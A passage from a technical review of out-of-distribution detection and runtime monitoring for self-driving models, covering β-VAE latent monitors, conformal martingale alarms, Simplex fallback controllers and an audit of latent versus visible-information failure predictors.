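| Motion blur | 95.0 | 89.3 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| Average of ten | 83.6 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 66.8 |

The text-based monitor had the highest average, but on rain and fog it was barely better than flagging every image. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because they used the same sentences for every condition. The monitor's lead over ordinary ResNet-50 features is also small, and it was the best of 24 text-based versions. A version with a shorter description of abnormal scenes scored only 76.9. The VAE's average is about what flagging every image would achieve.

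Later work often uses sentences about both familiar and unfamiliar content, an approach that *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) examines in detail. The sentences about unfamiliar content don't have to name the exact object. In *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, Song and Lee (2025) chose descriptions at various distances in meaning from the known classes and trained a network to mark unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. *ALOOD* (2026) uses CLIP's text features to find unknown objects in laser measurements without camera images.

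Marking objects pixel by pixel solves the problem of the lost tyre, because the rest of the picture no longer dilutes its score. It also doesn't require text. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) combine a large segmentation model's areas of low confidence with a depth estimate from the same image. Depth can help distinguish a box from a dark patch on the road. They report strong results on road benchmarks without training on unusual objects or adjusting the model. But this kind of detector looks for objects, so it may not flag a snow-covered road.

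Whether a detector should flag snow depends partly on how "out-of-distribution" is defined. For Mao and colleagues, a change in the weather was what the monitor had to detect. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes that the environment keeps changing, and that a detector should still recognize known classes and reject only new kinds of content. An engineer whose planner drives well in snow would prefer a detector that ignores the weather, but if the planner fails in rain, the detector needs to flag rain.

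### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Computing per image | Best at detecting | Indication of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Familiar images to train a VAE | One encoder run and 20 decoder runs, all on a small network | Changes to the whole picture, such as night or camera faults | A map of where the errors are |
| Likelihood of the pixels | Familiar images to train a generative model | One run of that model | Images more complex than the training data, unless corrected | None |
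| Density of pretrained features | Familiar images to fit the density | One run of a large network and a small density model | Objects and most weather, though real rain is difficult | None |
| Similarity to sentences | Familiar images to set the threshold, and the sentences | One run of CLIP's image network, as the sentences need encoding only once | Conditions that the sentences describe well | The sentences whose similarity changed |
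| Unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel | None for some methods, training images and text for others | One run of a large segmentation network, plus a depth network in some methods | Small objects on the road | The object's position |

For a team that already has a driving model with a VAE, the reconstruction score is the easiest to add, and average brightness is a useful baseline to compare it with. Other teams would do better to start with density estimation on Grounding DINO's features, which detected both unfamiliar objects and unusual weather in the 2025 comparison. That comparison doesn't report running times, so a team would have to measure whether the car's own computer can run the network as fast as the camera produces images.

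Running a feature monitor alongside a detector of unfamiliar objects would cover more kinds of change than either alone. But if each wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames and their mistakes are independent, 9.75% of ordinary frames would set off at least one of them. Combining evidence from successive frames can remove some of these false alarms if the mistakes don't persist from one frame to the next.

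## Detecting unfamiliar scenes over time and naming the cause

A monitor that checks each frame separately can raise an alarm over a single odd shadow, and the alarm often doesn't show what is unfamiliar about the scene. In 2021, Ramakrishna and colleagues addressed both problems with a β-VAE. They identified the latent dimensions that respond most to rain and to brightness, then combined the evidence from those dimensions over successive frames. Their method is the most developed of those that select latent dimensions by their sensitivity to the scene.

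The steering network doesn't take the latent dimensions as input, so the alarm can identify what changed in the image but not what caused a steering error.

### One network per feature

The method grew out of an earlier attempt by some of the same researchers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a separate β-VAE for each of three features of recorded street scenes. They trained the time-of-day network, for example, only on daytime images. They then picked the latent dimension whose average KL differed most between the training images and a validation set that included night images. The monitor flagged an image if that dimension's KL exceeded a threshold.

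| Feature | Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 1% | 95% |
| Traffic | 10% | 74% |
| Pedestrians | 0% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates are probably underestimates. The time-of-day threshold was the 75th percentile of the training images, so a quarter of those images would have set off the alarm. The 100 familiar test images came from a single scene, which may have been an easy one.

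The perfect score for pedestrians is doubtful too. The familiar images showed light traffic without pedestrians, and the unfamiliar ones showed heavy traffic with pedestrians, so a network that detected only traffic could have scored 100%. Also, none of the networks could reconstruct pedestrians.

Sundar and colleagues found the method unreliable in scenes with varied backgrounds, even with 100 latent dimensions, and blamed the single threshold for many false alarms. They planned to combine evidence from a series of images instead.

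### Choosing five of 30 dimensions

The 2021 method uses one network for all features. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained it on eight CARLA scenes and grouped six of them by the feature that varied. One group had three scenes with rain settings of 5%, 40% and 50%, and the other had three with brightness settings of 9%, 25% and 40%.

The number of latent dimensions and the KL weight β were chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Each trial trained a network and measured its disentanglement. The search found the best settings, 30 dimensions and β = 1.4, after 16 trials. It took 14 hours, while a grid search of all 360 combinations took 182 hours and led to the same choice. Thirty was the smallest number of dimensions in the search range, so a smaller number might have done better.

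The measure of disentanglement was the mutual information gap. For each feature, it takes the difference in information between the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about that feature, divides it by the feature's entropy, and averages the results over all features. The score ranges from 0, when the top two dimensions carry equal information about every feature, to 1, when each feature is determined by a single dimension and no other dimension carries information about it.

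The best score was 0.0018. For a feature with three equally common values, the entropy is 1.58 bits, so this score corresponds to a gap of about 0.003 bits. The most informative dimension for each feature carried barely more information about it than the second most informative. The score measures only this difference, so both dimensions could have carried a lot of information or hardly any. A gap this small gives almost no support for calling any single dimension "rain".

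To rank the dimensions for each feature, the method works as follows:

1. For each pair of successive images in a scene, calculate how much each dimension's KL term changes, ignoring the sign.
2. Average these changes over the scene.
3. Calculate the variance of the averages across the three scenes in the group.
4. Keep the four dimensions with the highest variance.

| Group | Highest-ranked dimensions, with their variances |
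|---|---|
| Rain | 2 (0.09), 25 (0.06), 0 (0.05), 29 (0.02) |
| Brightness | 25 (0.16), 0 (0.09), 20 (0.07), 2 (0.07) |

The two lists contain five different dimensions, which together serve as the detector. Dimension 2 alone also identifies rain, and dimension 25 alone identifies brightness.

This ranking can miss the most useful dimension. Suppose a dimension's KL is 0.5 on every frame of a dry scene and 2.0 on every frame of a wet one. This dimension separates the scenes perfectly, but its KL never changes between successive frames, so its average change is zero in both scenes and the variance is also zero. The 2020 method would have found this dimension because it compared average KL between sets of images.

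In the tests, three networks chosen without the disentanglement score had F1 scores 5 to 16 percentage points higher with five selected dimensions than with all dimensions. Choosing the network by its disentanglement score improved on the best of these results by only about one point.

### From a KL score to an alarm

Ramakrishna and colleagues turned the KL scores into an alarm by adapting a procedure from *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020). For each frame, the monitor averages the KL terms of the five dimensions, then calculates a conformal p-value, the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. The calibration images are 2,000 familiar images that the network didn't train on. If 100 of them score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is 0.05.

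If a new frame comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so its p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Low p-values should therefore be rare in familiar conditions, and a run of them is evidence that conditions have changed.

A martingale measures the strength of this evidence. It works like the stake of a gambler who bets on low p-values. Each frame multiplies the stake by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the stake by 2.5 and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If the p-values are spread evenly, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The best ε isn't known in advance, so the formula averages over all of them:

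M = ∫₀¹ (product of εp^(ε−1) over the last 20 frames) dε

The last step is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which responds only if the martingale stays high:

S = max(0, previous S + log M − 14)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds 100. The 14 is a drift term that pulls S back towards zero during ordinary driving.

If all 20 p-values are 0.1, log M is about 8. This is below 14, so S stays at zero and there is no alarm. Even p-values that stayed at 0.06 indefinitely would not set it off. If log M stays at 20, which takes p-values of about 0.04, S rises by 6 per frame and passes 100 after 17 frames, or 1.3 seconds at 13 frames per second.

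These settings cause much of the delay. Suppose the p-values are 0.5 until heavy rain starts and 0.0005 afterwards, where 0.0005 means that only one calibration image scores as high as the rainy frame. The window still contains frames from before the rain, so log M doesn't pass 14 until the seventh rainy frame, and the alarm comes on the 13th.

The printed formula also breaks down when a frame scores higher than every calibration image. Its p-value is then zero, which makes M infinite. S becomes infinite too and can never come down again. A familiar frame has a 1 in 2,001 chance of this, which would mean once every two and a half minutes if frames were independent. The usual remedy is to smooth the p-value with a random number U between 0 and 1:

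p = (a + U × (1 + t)) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration images, a is the number that score higher than the frame, and t is the number that tie with it. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) includes a random term like U in its p-values. Setting U to 1 instead makes the results repeatable. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/2,001, and the monitor is slightly less likely to raise an alarm.

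### Why video breaks the guarantee

Martingales are attractive because they can guarantee a limit on the chance of a false alarm. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) cites Ville's inequality as the basis for this guarantee. If a martingale starts at 1 and the p-values behave as they should, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses α = 0.001, so it raises an alarm when the martingale reaches 1,000. Twenty p-values of 0.1 would pass that threshold, giving a martingale of about 2,900. The 2021 drift term of 14 corresponds to a martingale of 1.2 million.

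The allowance has to be this large because the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Successive video frames violate this. In the 2021 tests the car moved at 0.5 m/s, so a window of 20 frames covered 77 cm of road. If the first frame looked slightly unusual and had a p-value of 0.05, the other 19 probably did too, and the monitor would count what is really one observation many times. That gives a log M of 16, and if the view stayed the same, the alarm would sound after 44 frames.

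The guarantee requires the frames in a short window to be exchangeable with one another and with the calibration images. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the frames can count as exchangeable with one another if they arrive much faster than the scene changes and differ mainly by random noise. This argument doesn't cover the calibration images, which come from other places. In one of their test runs on familiar scenes, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, and the score rose until the car had passed it.

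The sliding window weakens the guarantee further. Even if the frames were independent, the guarantee would limit the chance of a false alarm in each window, not over a whole drive. Ramakrishna and colleagues set the drift term and threshold by hand, based on the false alarms in trial runs.

*CODiT* (2022) treats a window of frames as a single item and compares it with windows from the training conditions. This accounts for the similarity of frames within a window, but overlapping windows still share most of their frames.

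Evenly spread p-values don't prove that nothing has changed, either. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that p-values can stay evenly spread after a drastic change, even when the score is based on full knowledge of the original conditions. The KL score also misses some changes. If a latent mean moves from −1 to 1 and its standard deviation stays the same, its KL doesn't change, because the formula squares the mean.

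### Results in the simulator

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the monitor on five 20-second scenes. One was familiar throughout, and the other four changed after two seconds: rain rose from 40% to 60%, brightness rose from 25% to 60%, both rose together, or the car was on a road that the training data lacked.

In the plotted runs, the detector raised no alarm in the familiar scene but did in the other four. Dimension 2 passed its own threshold when the rain increased, dimension 25 when the brightness increased, and both dimensions when rain and brightness increased together. Neither dimension passed its threshold on the new road, so the researchers concluded that some other feature had changed.

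The F1 score was 97% over the familiar scene, the new road and the scene with both changes. The swapped formulas for precision and recall don't affect it, because F1 is symmetric in the two. The "minimum sensitivity" of 96% is meant to be the lower of the recall values for rain and brightness, but if it was calculated with the printed formula, it is the lower of the two precision values.

On the new road, the monitor's explanations had a reported precision of 46%. The printed formula again gives recall, so the monitor recognized fewer than half of the new-road frames as unfamiliar for a reason other than rain or brightness. If the formula is wrong and the figure is precision, more than half of the frames it put in this category did not belong there. Either way, the explanations were much less reliable than the alarms.

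The comparison monitors did even worse at explaining the new road, at about 1%. Some were VAEs that used reconstruction error, and others were Deep SVDD networks, which map familiar images close to a single point and use the distance from that point as the score. Each network learned to detect either rain or brightness, so a pair was used to cover both.

| Monitor | Time per frame | Average delay | Memory |
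|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE with five dimensions | 74 ms | 12.6 frames | 2.5 GB |
| One Deep SVDD network | 41 ms | 11.0 frames | 3.2 GB |
| Pair of Deep SVDD networks | 43 ms | 11.2 frames | 6.4 GB |
| One reconstruction VAE | 53 ms | 13.0 frames | 3.6 GB |
| Pair of reconstruction VAEs | 57 ms | 12.9 frames | 7.2 GB |

The β-VAE's main advantage was its low memory use, as identifying the feature added only 0.23 GB. Ramakrishna and colleagues project that covering the 38 labels of a real driving dataset would take 11 GB with their method and 137 GB with separate reconstruction VAEs. This projection assumes that a single network could separate 38 features, although theirs barely separated two.

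It was also the slowest. At 13 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 77 ms, which left it 3 ms to spare. Using all 30 dimensions raised the time to about 400 ms. The encoder outputs every dimension in one pass and each KL term takes only a few arithmetic operations, so the program itself was probably inefficient.

They also built a detector for sudden changes, which averages the KL over 20 frames and applies a CUSUM with lower settings. It detected jumps in brightness after about 11 frames. Because it subtracts a fixed amount instead of the recent average, it responds more to a high KL than to a change in KL. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, says monitors need to detect slow changes as well as sudden ones, but the changes in the 2021 scenes were abrupt.

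In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos tested detection of a gradual change, using a car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle while the rain slowly increased. A Deep SVDD network with a 20-frame window raised no false alarms in 108 familiar runs and detected all 92 runs with unfamiliar rain. The average delay was 13.3 frames, or 0.7 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the threshold on the same runs, so new runs would probably give slightly worse results.

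They also painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a steering network. The monitor flagged all 105 attacks, but only 69 caused a crash. It correctly detected the unfamiliar lines but could not distinguish the dangerous ones.

### Results on recorded images

Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried nuImages, a set of real street images taken twice a second. They trained on four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians, and treated scenes that lacked one or the other as unfamiliar. The search again yielded 30 dimensions, this time with β = 1.1, and the best disentanglement score was only 0.0006.

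The detector flagged 65 of the 70 unfamiliar images. It missed the first five, a delay of 2.5 seconds at two images per second. The dimension for pedestrians missed the first nine.

The detector raised no false alarms on the familiar scene, but that scene had only 30 images, the same as the martingale's window, so the window filled only at the end. The dimension for traffic did rise on two of these images. It is unclear how well the detector did on the unfamiliar scene, because the paper describes the traffic there as mostly normal in one place and mostly absent in another.

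The unfamiliar scene, a street without pedestrians, was easy to drive through. Such streets are rare in this training set but safer than most others in it.

### Labels and shared dimensions

The method can name only features that someone has labelled and grouped in advance. An engineer needs one set of scenes that differ mainly in rain, another set that differ mainly in brightness, and so on for each feature. A simulator can produce these sets easily, but in nuImages several features often changed at once, and the researchers had to choose the boundaries between groups by hand.

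Correlated features, such as rain and darkness, tend to affect the same latent dimensions. When one dimension responds to both, Ramakrishna and colleagues name both as the cause, so a dark but dry road could set off an alarm for rain. Even in their simulated scenes, where the two features varied separately, dimension 25 ranked second for rain.

Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, point out that nothing in the 2021 training ties a feature to a particular dimension, so the match can change. They instead assign dimensions to each feature before training. The training data consists of groups of images, some of which differ in only one feature. The loss penalises the network if that feature's dimensions don't respond to the difference or if any others do. On CARLA images, the resulting monitors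 had an AUROC of 0.98 for unfamiliar rain and 0.89 for an unfamiliar city.

This still requires someone to group the images, though not to label every feature of every image. The same team later trained a compact copy of the network that runs on a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025, *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*). The copy keeps the match between features and dimensions, but only if the original network had already learned it.

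Settings don't transfer reliably between datasets either. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, warn that β has to suit the training data. But *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) again arrived at 30 dimensions and β = 1.4, for a small robot car whose monitor was trained on low and medium light and had to detect bright light.

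### Sequential monitors since 2025

Newer monitors are better at detecting unfamiliar scenes over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces hand-tuned thresholds with a target for how long the monitor should run, on average, before a false alarm. The engineer chooses the target and sets the CUSUM threshold to meet it.

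Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, also model the dependence between successive moments. They monitor a network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. In familiar driving, the network's errors switch between a low and a high level. The chance of switching at each step ranges from 15% when cars follow one another on a highway to 91% in areas crowded with pedestrians. A monitor that doesn't account for this pattern could wrongly flag a familiar but busy junction as unfamiliar.

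Their monitor therefore uses pairs of successive errors, which reflect both how large the errors are and how often their level switches. It collects the errors in blocks of 50, measures how far the pairs in each block differ from those in familiar driving, and adds up the differences in a cumulative sum (CUSUM). In theory, raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the detection delay grows only linearly.

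| Dataset | AUROC of the new monitor | AUROC of the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Mixed city traffic | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dense city traffic | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The average delay was 17.5 time steps, compared with 26.9 for the best competing method at the same false-alarm setting. But Guo and Su give that setting as a mean time to false alarm of about 2, without a unit. The unit can't be time steps, because the printed algorithm can't raise an alarm before step 50. The number of false alarms on a real drive is therefore unclear.

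The unfamiliar scenes were artificial as well. Guo and Su shifted recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. The monitor can check a prediction only after other vehicles have moved, and it doesn't indicate a cause.

*EvoEye* (2026) predicts collisions rather than detecting unfamiliar scenes. It combines signals from the different parts of Apollo, a complete driving system, and tracks them over time. With the false-alarm rate set at 5% of frames, its recall was 38 percentage points higher than the best competing method's in one type of scenario and 30 points higher in the other. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in the first type and 2.8 seconds before it in the second. EvoEye also searches for situations it predicted wrongly and learns from them, so it needs a simulator where cars can crash safely.

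An engineer who wants a named cause can also choose the conditions first and train a network to estimate them. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) does this for safety rules about what has happened over time, such as how close a pedestrian has been. A single calibration covers every rule built from the same set of conditions. On recorded Waymo drives, the estimates stayed within their margins as often as guaranteed. Such a monitor can identify which rule the car may have broken, but it can't report a problem that none of its rules describe.

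### Handing control to a second controller

When the 2021 monitor raised an alarm, it switched steering to a second controller. This arrangement follows the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller, a more dependable fallback controller and a module that switches between them.

The fallback was CARLA's autopilot, which steers using the simulator's own information about the road, so rain on the camera can't affect it. No real car has such a controller. The published plots show the steering going wrong just before the switch. Ramakrishna and colleagues don't report how many crashes the switch prevented.

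On a real road, the fallback has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm. If it relies on the same camera as the main controller, heavy rain may cause both to fail. A fallback that uses radar would avoid this, if radar alone is enough to keep the car on the road.

The fallback also has to recover from wherever the first controller has left the car. A delay of 12.6 frames is about one second, in which the test car travelled half a metre. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 13 m in that time. If the bad steering had turned it 3° away from the lane, it would be 0.7 m off course when the fallback took over. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side.

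*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback needs to be verified but doesn't need to match the main controller's abilities, so a controller that can only slow down and pull over may be enough. Simply braking is a weaker option, because a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes when it can't find a path that passes its safety checks, and acknowledges that braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a checked path.

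Planning a good response can take too long in an emergency. The system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) therefore finds and stores safe destinations during normal operation, so that after an alarm it only has to plan the final route. The researchers tested it on a drone that had to land on a suitable roof.

Identifying the cause can help determine how the car should respond. Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest switching to a more cautious driving model in rain and returning control to a human on an unfamiliar kind of road. But if the monitor misidentifies a new road as rain, the car would switch to the cautious model, which may handle the road no better than the first one. Until the explanations are more reliable than they were on the new road in 2021, the default response should be safe whatever the cause.

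The car also needs a rule for switching back from the fallback. The 2021 CUSUM, S, has no upper limit, so it can stay above the threshold long after the rain has stopped. If all 20 p-values are 0.0005, log M is 89, and ten seconds at that value raises S to nearly 10,000. In ordinary driving, S then falls by about 16 per frame, so it takes more than 45 seconds to drop below 100. Cai and Koutsoukos reset S to zero after each alarm, but if it is still raining, the alarm returns within two frames. To keep the car from switching back and forth, the fallback should stay in control until log M has been low for several seconds.

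## Checking that a latent monitor adds information, and setting its alarm

Latent features can predict a model's failures even when simpler signals would predict them just as well. If a planner makes most of its large errors at high speed, a monitor could detect them from the planner's internal features, which reflect the speed, or directly from the measured speed. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues published an audit comparing the two approaches on two driving networks. Their latent monitors predicted failures well, but monitors that used only visible information, such as the car's speed and planned path, did about as well or better.

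### Novelty, prediction and added information

Advani and colleagues asked three questions about each network:

1. Is the network wrong more often when its features are unusual? To find out, they reduced the features with PCA, described the training data as a mixture of bell curves and used low probability under that mixture as a novelty score. This needs no failure labels, except to set an alarm threshold.
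2. Can a monitor learn to predict failures from the features? For this they trained probes, which are small networks that take the features as input while the driving network stays frozen. A probe can learn that a common situation is dangerous, which a novelty score can't.
3. Do the features improve a monitor that already has the visible information? They trained one monitor on the visible information and another on the same information plus the features, then compared them on the same frames.

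Most work on latent monitors stops at the second question. A good answer shows that the features contain information about failures, but the car's speed or planned path may contain the same information.

### Errors in lane maps

The audit's simpler case is LaneSegNet, a network that turns images from seven cameras into a map of the nearby lanes. Advani and colleagues matched each predicted lane within 25 m of the car to a real one and measured the average gap between their lines. They counted a frame as a failure if this gap, averaged over all matched lanes, was more than 0.5 m.

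| Information given to the monitor | Type of monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features | Novelty score | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty score | 0.729 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Probe | 0.773 |
| Camera and bird's-eye-view features | Probe | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Trained network | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both sets of features | Trained network | 0.811 |

The best monitor used only 167 numbers that summarize the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness. A lane that suddenly narrows or nearly duplicates another is probably wrong, and a monitor can detect such errors without the network's internal features.

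Adding the features lowered the AUROC by 0.014, but chance could explain such a small difference. To check, Advani and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew recordings at random from the validation set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, then calculated both monitors' AUROCs on it and subtracted one from the other. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences ran from −0.035 to 0.008. Because a difficult recording lowers both monitors' scores, testing them on the same draw lets the subtraction remove most of that effect.

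The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features help or hurt, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. When the researchers repeated the comparison with five training runs of each monitor, the average difference was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. A gain of 0.02 is still possible, but 0.05 is not very plausible.

They also kept the two monitors separate and combined only their final scores, which raised the AUROC by 0.007 (interval −0.002 to 0.015). This made almost no practical difference. With the riskiest 20% of frames rejected, the failure rate among the rest was 32.9% without the latent features and 32.8% with them.

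The output can be more useful to a probe than the features the network calculates it from, even though the complete features in principle contain everything about the predicted lanes. The probes received only a summary of those features, with each quarter of the bird's-eye-view grid averaged to one number per channel, which loses the exact shape of a lane. A small network with limited training data also learns more easily from a lane's measured width than from hundreds of abstract numbers. The result therefore describes what a practical probe can extract, and a much larger probe with the full grid might do better.

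### Errors in planned paths

The other network was VAD, the end-to-end planner. A frame counted as a failure if VAD's planned path averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, or if it hit another road user that the human's path avoided. Of the 5,119 validation frames, 1,606 (31%) were failures.

| Information given to the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image features (novelty score) | 0.500 |
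| Bird's-eye-view features (novelty score) | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and route instruction | 0.753 |
| Planned path and route instruction | 0.815 |
| Planning features | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, planned path and route instruction | 0.900 |
| All of these and the planning features | 0.890 |

The novelty scores were useless here, although a similar score had worked moderately well for lane maps. The planning features, 512 numbers that VAD computes just before it outputs its path, predicted failures well, and better than either the vehicle state or the planned path alone. From these results alone, Advani and colleagues could have concluded that a monitor needs access to the planner's internal features.

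The conclusion changed when they gave one monitor both the vehicle state and the path. The AUROC rose to 0.900, even though these and the route instruction come to only 24 numbers. Adding the planning features didn't improve it. The combination probably works so well partly because the monitor can use mismatches between the two. A path that covers 30 m in three seconds is normal for a car moving at 10 m/s but suspicious for one that is standing still.

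The difference between the monitors is large enough to matter. Rejecting the riskiest 20% of frames lowered the failure rate from 31.4% to 20.0% with a monitor that used the planning features, 17.1% with one that used the visible information and 17.6% with one that used both. Of the roughly 1,024 frames rejected, about 908 were failures with the visible-information monitor and about 787 with the planning-feature monitor.

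### Labels that the planned path can't give away

This comparison may be unfair to the latent features, because the failure label depends on the planned path and the winning monitor takes that path as input. That monitor could score well by recognizing paths that tend to differ from a human's, even if those paths are safe.

Speed alone can produce this effect. Suppose a planner's speed is always 10% too high. At 20 m/s, its path is on average 3.5 m ahead of the human's over the six points that VAD plans, which counts as a failure. At 2 m/s, the average gap is 0.35 m, which doesn't. A monitor could then predict the label from the car's speed without measuring the quality of the plan. Differences in pace were very common. Three seconds into the plan, 79% of the planned paths were more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human's position, while 32% were more than 1 m to one side.

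Advani and colleagues therefore tested two labels that depend on information the visible-information monitor doesn't receive, the first on the positions of other road users and the second on the map. The first label is whether the planned path brings the car within 1 m of another vehicle or a pedestrian, which happened in 13% of frames. The second is whether the planned path touches the edge of the road when the human's path doesn't, which happened in 15%.

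| Failure label | Planning features | Visible information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Contact with the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |

For road edges, the monitor with visible information still did best, even though it had no map. It probably learned that fast or sharply curved paths touch the edge more often. This makes it unlikely that the earlier result came only from the overlap between the label and the path.

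The result for other road users is weaker evidence. The planning features and the visible information did equally well, but two monitors with the same AUROC can catch different failures, so combining them could help. Advani and colleagues write that adding latent features brought no clear improvement for either label, but they report a combined monitor only for the road edge. The missing result matters because latent features have the best chance of helping with other road users. The planner represents nearby vehicles internally, and the car's speed and path don't show where those vehicles are.

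### Turns that look like failures

The audit also shows how a high AUROC can be misleading. Advani and colleagues labelled a frame a failure if the planned path pointed more than 10° away from the human's during its final second. The planning features had an AUROC of 0.910 for this label, and the visible information had 0.922. But the route instruction alone had 0.795, even though it doesn't measure the quality of the plan.

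Large heading errors are common in turns but rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by detecting turns. On strongly curved paths, where most heading failures occur, every monitor performed close to chance. Turns may also explain the link between the impact score and steering error.

The monitors could still distinguish failures from successes to some extent on curves when the label was sideways distance. These failures occurred on 25% of nearly straight paths and 53% of strongly curved ones, and the best AUROC on the strongly curved paths was about 0.70. A single figure for all driving would not have shown this difference between the two labels.

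### Limits of the audit

The audit, a preprint, tested two networks on recorded drives, so VAD's plans never controlled the car. The test counts a path that passes 0.8 m from a parked car as a failure, but if VAD had been driving, its next plan might have corrected the path. The label for lane maps measures only matched lanes, so it leaves out lanes that the network missed or falsely detected.

The validation frames come from the same collections as the training data, and Advani and colleagues did not add fog, snow or unfamiliar roads. The low AUROCs for novelty therefore show that unusual features were not a sign of bad plans in fairly ordinary driving. We can't conclude from them that VAD's features fail to detect unfamiliar conditions.

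None of the monitors used a sensitivity score based on changing latent dimensions. Such a score could contain information that the output lacks. For example, two frames can both produce a steering command of 2°, while a small latent change moves one command by 0.1° and the other by 5°. A sensitivity score measures this difference directly, whereas a probe would have to learn it from the features.

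An engineer can test this on the model that Bairouk and colleagues built. The baseline monitor would receive the car's speed, the current steering command and the commands from the previous second. Another monitor would receive the same inputs plus the 32 impact scores. If its AUROC is 0.03 higher and the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.05, the scores add information. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.02, they probably aren't worth 65 controller runs per frame.

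### Evidence in favour of internal features

Several researchers have built monitors on internal features and reported good results. The closest to the audit's planner monitors is *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which a later version of the paper calls RiskMonitor. It uses loss prediction, in which an added network learns to estimate the main network's training loss, here the part of the planner's loss that penalises collisions. Its inputs are the internal features that the planner uses for its own path and for the movements of other road users.

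These features are a sensible choice for predicting collisions, because a collision depends on where other road users will be. But many planners also output detected vehicles and their predicted paths. A strong baseline for predicting collisions would include these outputs, the car's own speed and its planned path. Advani and colleagues' baseline didn't include the other vehicles, so it was not the strongest possible baseline either.

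*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) combines a novelty score with a prediction of driving violations. The novelty score is the probability density of the planner's internal scene features, estimated with flow matching, which trains a network to transform a simple distribution into the distribution of the data. The paper tests it with four planners on nuPlan, a dataset with 73 types of driving scenario. The more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, counted as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The AUROCs below are averages over the four planners, in simulations where other vehicles react to the car.

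| What the monitor had to detect | *REDOUBT* | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar type of scenario | 0.821 | 0.757 |
| Collision that was the car's fault | 0.757 | 0.657 |
| Leaving the drivable area | 0.795 | 0.671 |

The best competing method for unfamiliar scenarios was another density estimate on internal features. The only competing method for the two violations was an energy score, a formula that summarizes the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

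The results suggest that internal features add information to this confidence score. The score alone had an AUROC of 0.657 for collisions, the violation predictor had 0.721 without it, and the two together had 0.757. However, the score is a fixed formula, which makes it a weak baseline. In the audit of VAD, a trained monitor's AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.900 when it received the planned path as well as the vehicle state and route instruction. Wang and colleagues did not test a monitor of that kind, so it is unclear how much of their predictor's advantage would remain. nuPlan's scenario types are also defined by simple driving attributes, and some may be recognizable from the car's speed and acceleration.

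The errors at a fixed threshold are less encouraging than the AUROCs. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenarios also accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones. A threshold that caught 95% of collisions also flagged 58% of the runs without a collision.

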